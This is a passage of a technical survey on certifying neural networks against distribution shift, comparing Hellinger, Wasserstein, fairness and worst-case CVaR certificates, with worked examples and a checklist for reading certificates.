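Suppose the loss lies between 0 and M, and has mean μ and variance v under P. If H(P, Q) ≤ ρ, write B = ρ²(2 − ρ²). Then

E_Q[loss] ≤ μ + 2(1 − ρ²)√(Bv) + B × (M − μ − v/(M − μ)),

provided ρ is below a limit that depends on μ, v and M. The bound uses nothing about the network except the mean and variance of its loss, so it works for any architecture and also for losses that jump.

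For an event A, the formula has a simple geometric form. The functions √p and √q are vectors of length 1, and the angle b between them satisfies cos b = 1 − H². Let a be the angle with sin² a = P(A), which measures how far √p is from the functions that are zero on A. Changing the distribution can increase this angle by at most b, so

Q(A) ≤ sin²(a + b) when a + b is at most a right angle.

This bound is exact over the Hellinger ball when P(A) is strictly between 0 and 1, because increasing the density on A and reducing it elsewhere gives a Q in the ball that attains the bound.

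In the running example, moving every input by 0.05 gives a Hellinger distance of 0.175. With a Hellinger radius of ρ = 0.176, the probability of a score of at least 0.8 is at most 0.086, compared with 0.299 for the W1 ball. For the mean score, the Lipschitz bound is lower, at 0.471 compared with 0.502 for the Hellinger bound.

Weber and colleagues compared their Hellinger bound with Cranko and colleagues' Lipschitz certificate and Sinha and colleagues' penalty certificate. The inputs came from a mixture of normal distributions, and the shifts were translations, so each shift could be measured in both Wasserstein and Hellinger distance. They varied the width and depth of small networks with ELU activations. Both Wasserstein certificates became looser as the networks grew, and the penalty certificate soon became vacuous as the shift increased. The Hellinger bound barely changed with network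 size.

This is expected from the formulas, since certified Lipschitz constants tend to grow with depth and a large γ makes the term γε² dominate the penalty certificate. Sinha and colleagues call the problem with a freely chosen radius intractable for deep networks.

But the comparison doesn't show that the Hellinger bound solves the same problem better, because the Wasserstein ball contains many distributions that the Hellinger ball excludes, even when the radii are matched on one translation. Normal inputs also favour the Hellinger distance, because a translated normal distribution still overlaps heavily with the original. If P were a point mass, moving it by any amount would give a Hellinger distance of 1.

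High dimensions cause a similar problem. Suppose an image has 784 pixels with independent normal noise of standard deviation 0.1. Raising every pixel by 0.01 gives a squared Hellinger distance H² of 0.62, and the upper bound on the probability of an event with reference probability 0.0023 becomes 0.89.

The method is much better suited to changes in how often different kinds of input appear. Weber and colleagues tested it on coloured digits, with a classifier that had learned to use the colour and failed when they swapped the colours. If 10% of the inputs have swapped colours, H² = 1 − √0.9 ≈ 0.051. For a classifier that makes no errors under P, the bound on the error rate is exactly 10%, which is the true error rate if the classifier gets every swapped digit wrong.

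They also certified an ImageNet classifier, and they describe the result as the first non-vacuous certificate of this kind at that scale. The sample-based version of their certificate holds with 99% confidence for a given radius, but it doesn't justify the choice of radius. They say estimating the Hellinger distance from data is still largely an open problem.

### Certificates of individual fairness

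Certificates over a Wasserstein ball can also cover properties other than the mean loss, such as individual fairness, which requires similar people to receive similar predictions. People may count as similar if they differ only in gender and features correlated with it. *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness* (Wicker, Piratia and Weller, 2023) defines the violation at an input x as the largest change in the prediction among people within a fair distance δ of x. It bounds the mean violation over every distribution in a Wasserstein ball of radius γ around the distribution of observed people.

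Certifying a bound on the violation for every possible input would be stricter, but would also constrain decisions about unrealistic applicants, such as a three-year-old billionaire seeking a business loan. The Wasserstein ball puts more weight on realistic applicants.

To certify one person, the method encloses everyone within a fair distance δ of that person in a box and computes the range of the network's outputs over it, which takes only two passes through the network. If the person moves by φ, enlarging the fair distance to δ + φ covers both the new input and everyone similar to it. The method then divides the transport budget among the observed people to maximize the sum of these upper bounds.

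The result is a valid certificate only if the solver finds the global maximum. Wicker and colleagues argue that it can, because each person's bound increases continuously with φ and this makes the problem quasi-convex. But a sum of increasing functions can have several local maxima. For example, maximising φ1² + 2φ2² with φ1 + φ2 ≤ 1 has a local maximum of 1 at (1, 0), while the global maximum is 2. A solver that stopped at (1, 0) would return a bound that is too low.

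The certificate may not cover plans that split one person's mass. The optimisation problem moves each person as a whole, but a Wasserstein ball also allows a tenth of that person's mass to move ten times as far. If a violation jumps from 0 to 1 at distance 1, moving the whole person by 0.1 leaves the mean violation at 0, while moving a tenth of the mass by 1 raises it to 0.1.

A Lipschitz constant avoids both problems. If the network has Lipschitz constant L and "similar" means the same set of changes at every input, the violation's Lipschitz constant is at most 2L, because both predictions in the comparison can change. The mean violation under Q is therefore at most its mean under P plus 2Lγ.

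In the experiments, the results depended heavily on training. On census data for predicting income, a network that ignored gender had an accuracy of 82.0% and a reported bound of 1.000 on the mean violation, which is vacuous. Training with the upper bound as a penalty lowered the reported bound to 0.042 and the accuracy to 72.5%. The ratio of the upper bound to the lower bound still grew to almost ten as the radius rose from 0.01 to 0.2.

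For a more realistic test, they chose radii by measuring Wasserstein distances between the distributions of people in different US states. This is a useful way to calibrate a radius, although the distances were estimated from samples and so have the limitations already described.

### Fixed mean and covariance

An engineer who knows only the mean and covariance of the inputs can certify a network without a reference distribution. *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (Kishida, 2025) gives a certificate that holds for every distribution with that mean and covariance. The certificate bounds CVaR, the mean of the worst share β of outcomes. If that mean satisfies a safety limit, at most a share β of outcomes can violate the limit.

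The method uses the same kind of activation constraints as LipSDP. It searches for multipliers that bound the network's safety violation from above, at every input, by a quadratic function of the input. For a quadratic function, a semidefinite program gives the exact worst-case CVaR over all distributions with a given mean and covariance. If this worst case is at most zero, the CVaR of the safety violation is too, because a loss that is no larger at any input can't have a larger CVaR.

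We can do the calculation by hand for the event that x1 + x2 is at least 0.8. The sum has mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.141, so its worst-case CVaR is

0.4 + 0.141 × √((1 − β)/β).

This equals 0.8 when β = 1/9, so the event's probability is at most 0.111. A sum that equals 0.8 with probability 1/9 and 0.35 otherwise has the right mean and variance and reaches this bound.

This certificate covers distributions with heavy tails or strange shapes, and it doesn't require measuring any distance between distributions. But it doesn't cover a change in the mean, so if both sensors start reading too high, the engineer needs a new certificate. An engineer who estimates the moments from samples must also allow for the estimation error. Kishida recommends checking the chosen β against CVaR on held-out data.

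### Choosing between the certificates

The table compares four assumptions on the threshold event in the running example. The last three columns show whether each assumption covers a translation of every input by 0.05, a fault that moves 1% of the inputs by 5 units, and rounding of each sensor reading to two decimals.

| Assumption about Q | Largest event probability | Translation | Rare fault | Rounding |
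|---|---|---|---|---|
| W∞ distance at most 0.05 | 0.0099 | yes | no | yes |
| Hellinger distance at most 0.176 | 0.086 | yes | yes | no |
| Same mean and covariance as P | 0.111 | no | no | no |
| W1 distance at most 0.05 | 0.299 | yes | yes | yes |

Rounding moves each input by less than 0.01, but it turns a continuous distribution into a discrete one, so the Hellinger distance between the two is 1. It also changes the covariance slightly, which is enough to violate the third assumption as stated.

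A Wasserstein certificate suits cases where the input values themselves shift, as with sensor drift, and the output changes gradually. A Hellinger certificate is better when familiar inputs become more or less common, or when a known share of the inputs is new. Kishida's method suits a system with reliable moments but no trustworthy model of the full distribution. Wicker and colleagues' certificate tests whether a population shift can make predictions less consistent between similar people, but it doesn't show that those predictions are accurate.

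### A checklist for reading a certificate

1. Check that L and ε use the same metric, including the scaling of each input. For a CIFAR-10 image, combining a Euclidean L with a maximum-norm radius can make the bound 55 times too small.

2. Find the proof that L is an upper bound. The largest gradient in a sample isn't enough, and a computed certificate also needs a margin for solver and rounding errors.

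3. Look for the evidence behind ε. It should concern the deployment conditions and the same order of Wasserstein distance as the theorem. A radius chosen by convention gives only a sensitivity analysis. If the ball is centred on a test set, the certificate also needs a step from the test set to P.

4. Find every place where a number becomes a decision. For an event probability, the proof needs a ramp, a margin or an exact distance calculation. If it relies on noise instead, the deployed system must add that noise, and a majority vote afterwards brings the jump back.

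5. If the constant is local, check where it holds. In a W1 or W2 ball, the bound must also account for mass that leaves the certified region.

6. Check that the bound isn't vacuous. Then compare it with an attack that uses the full freedom of the same ball. For the first network in the attack table, a certificate of 50% accuracy over the same W1 ball would contradict the 32.9% that WDA++ found, so at least one of the two results would have to be wrong.
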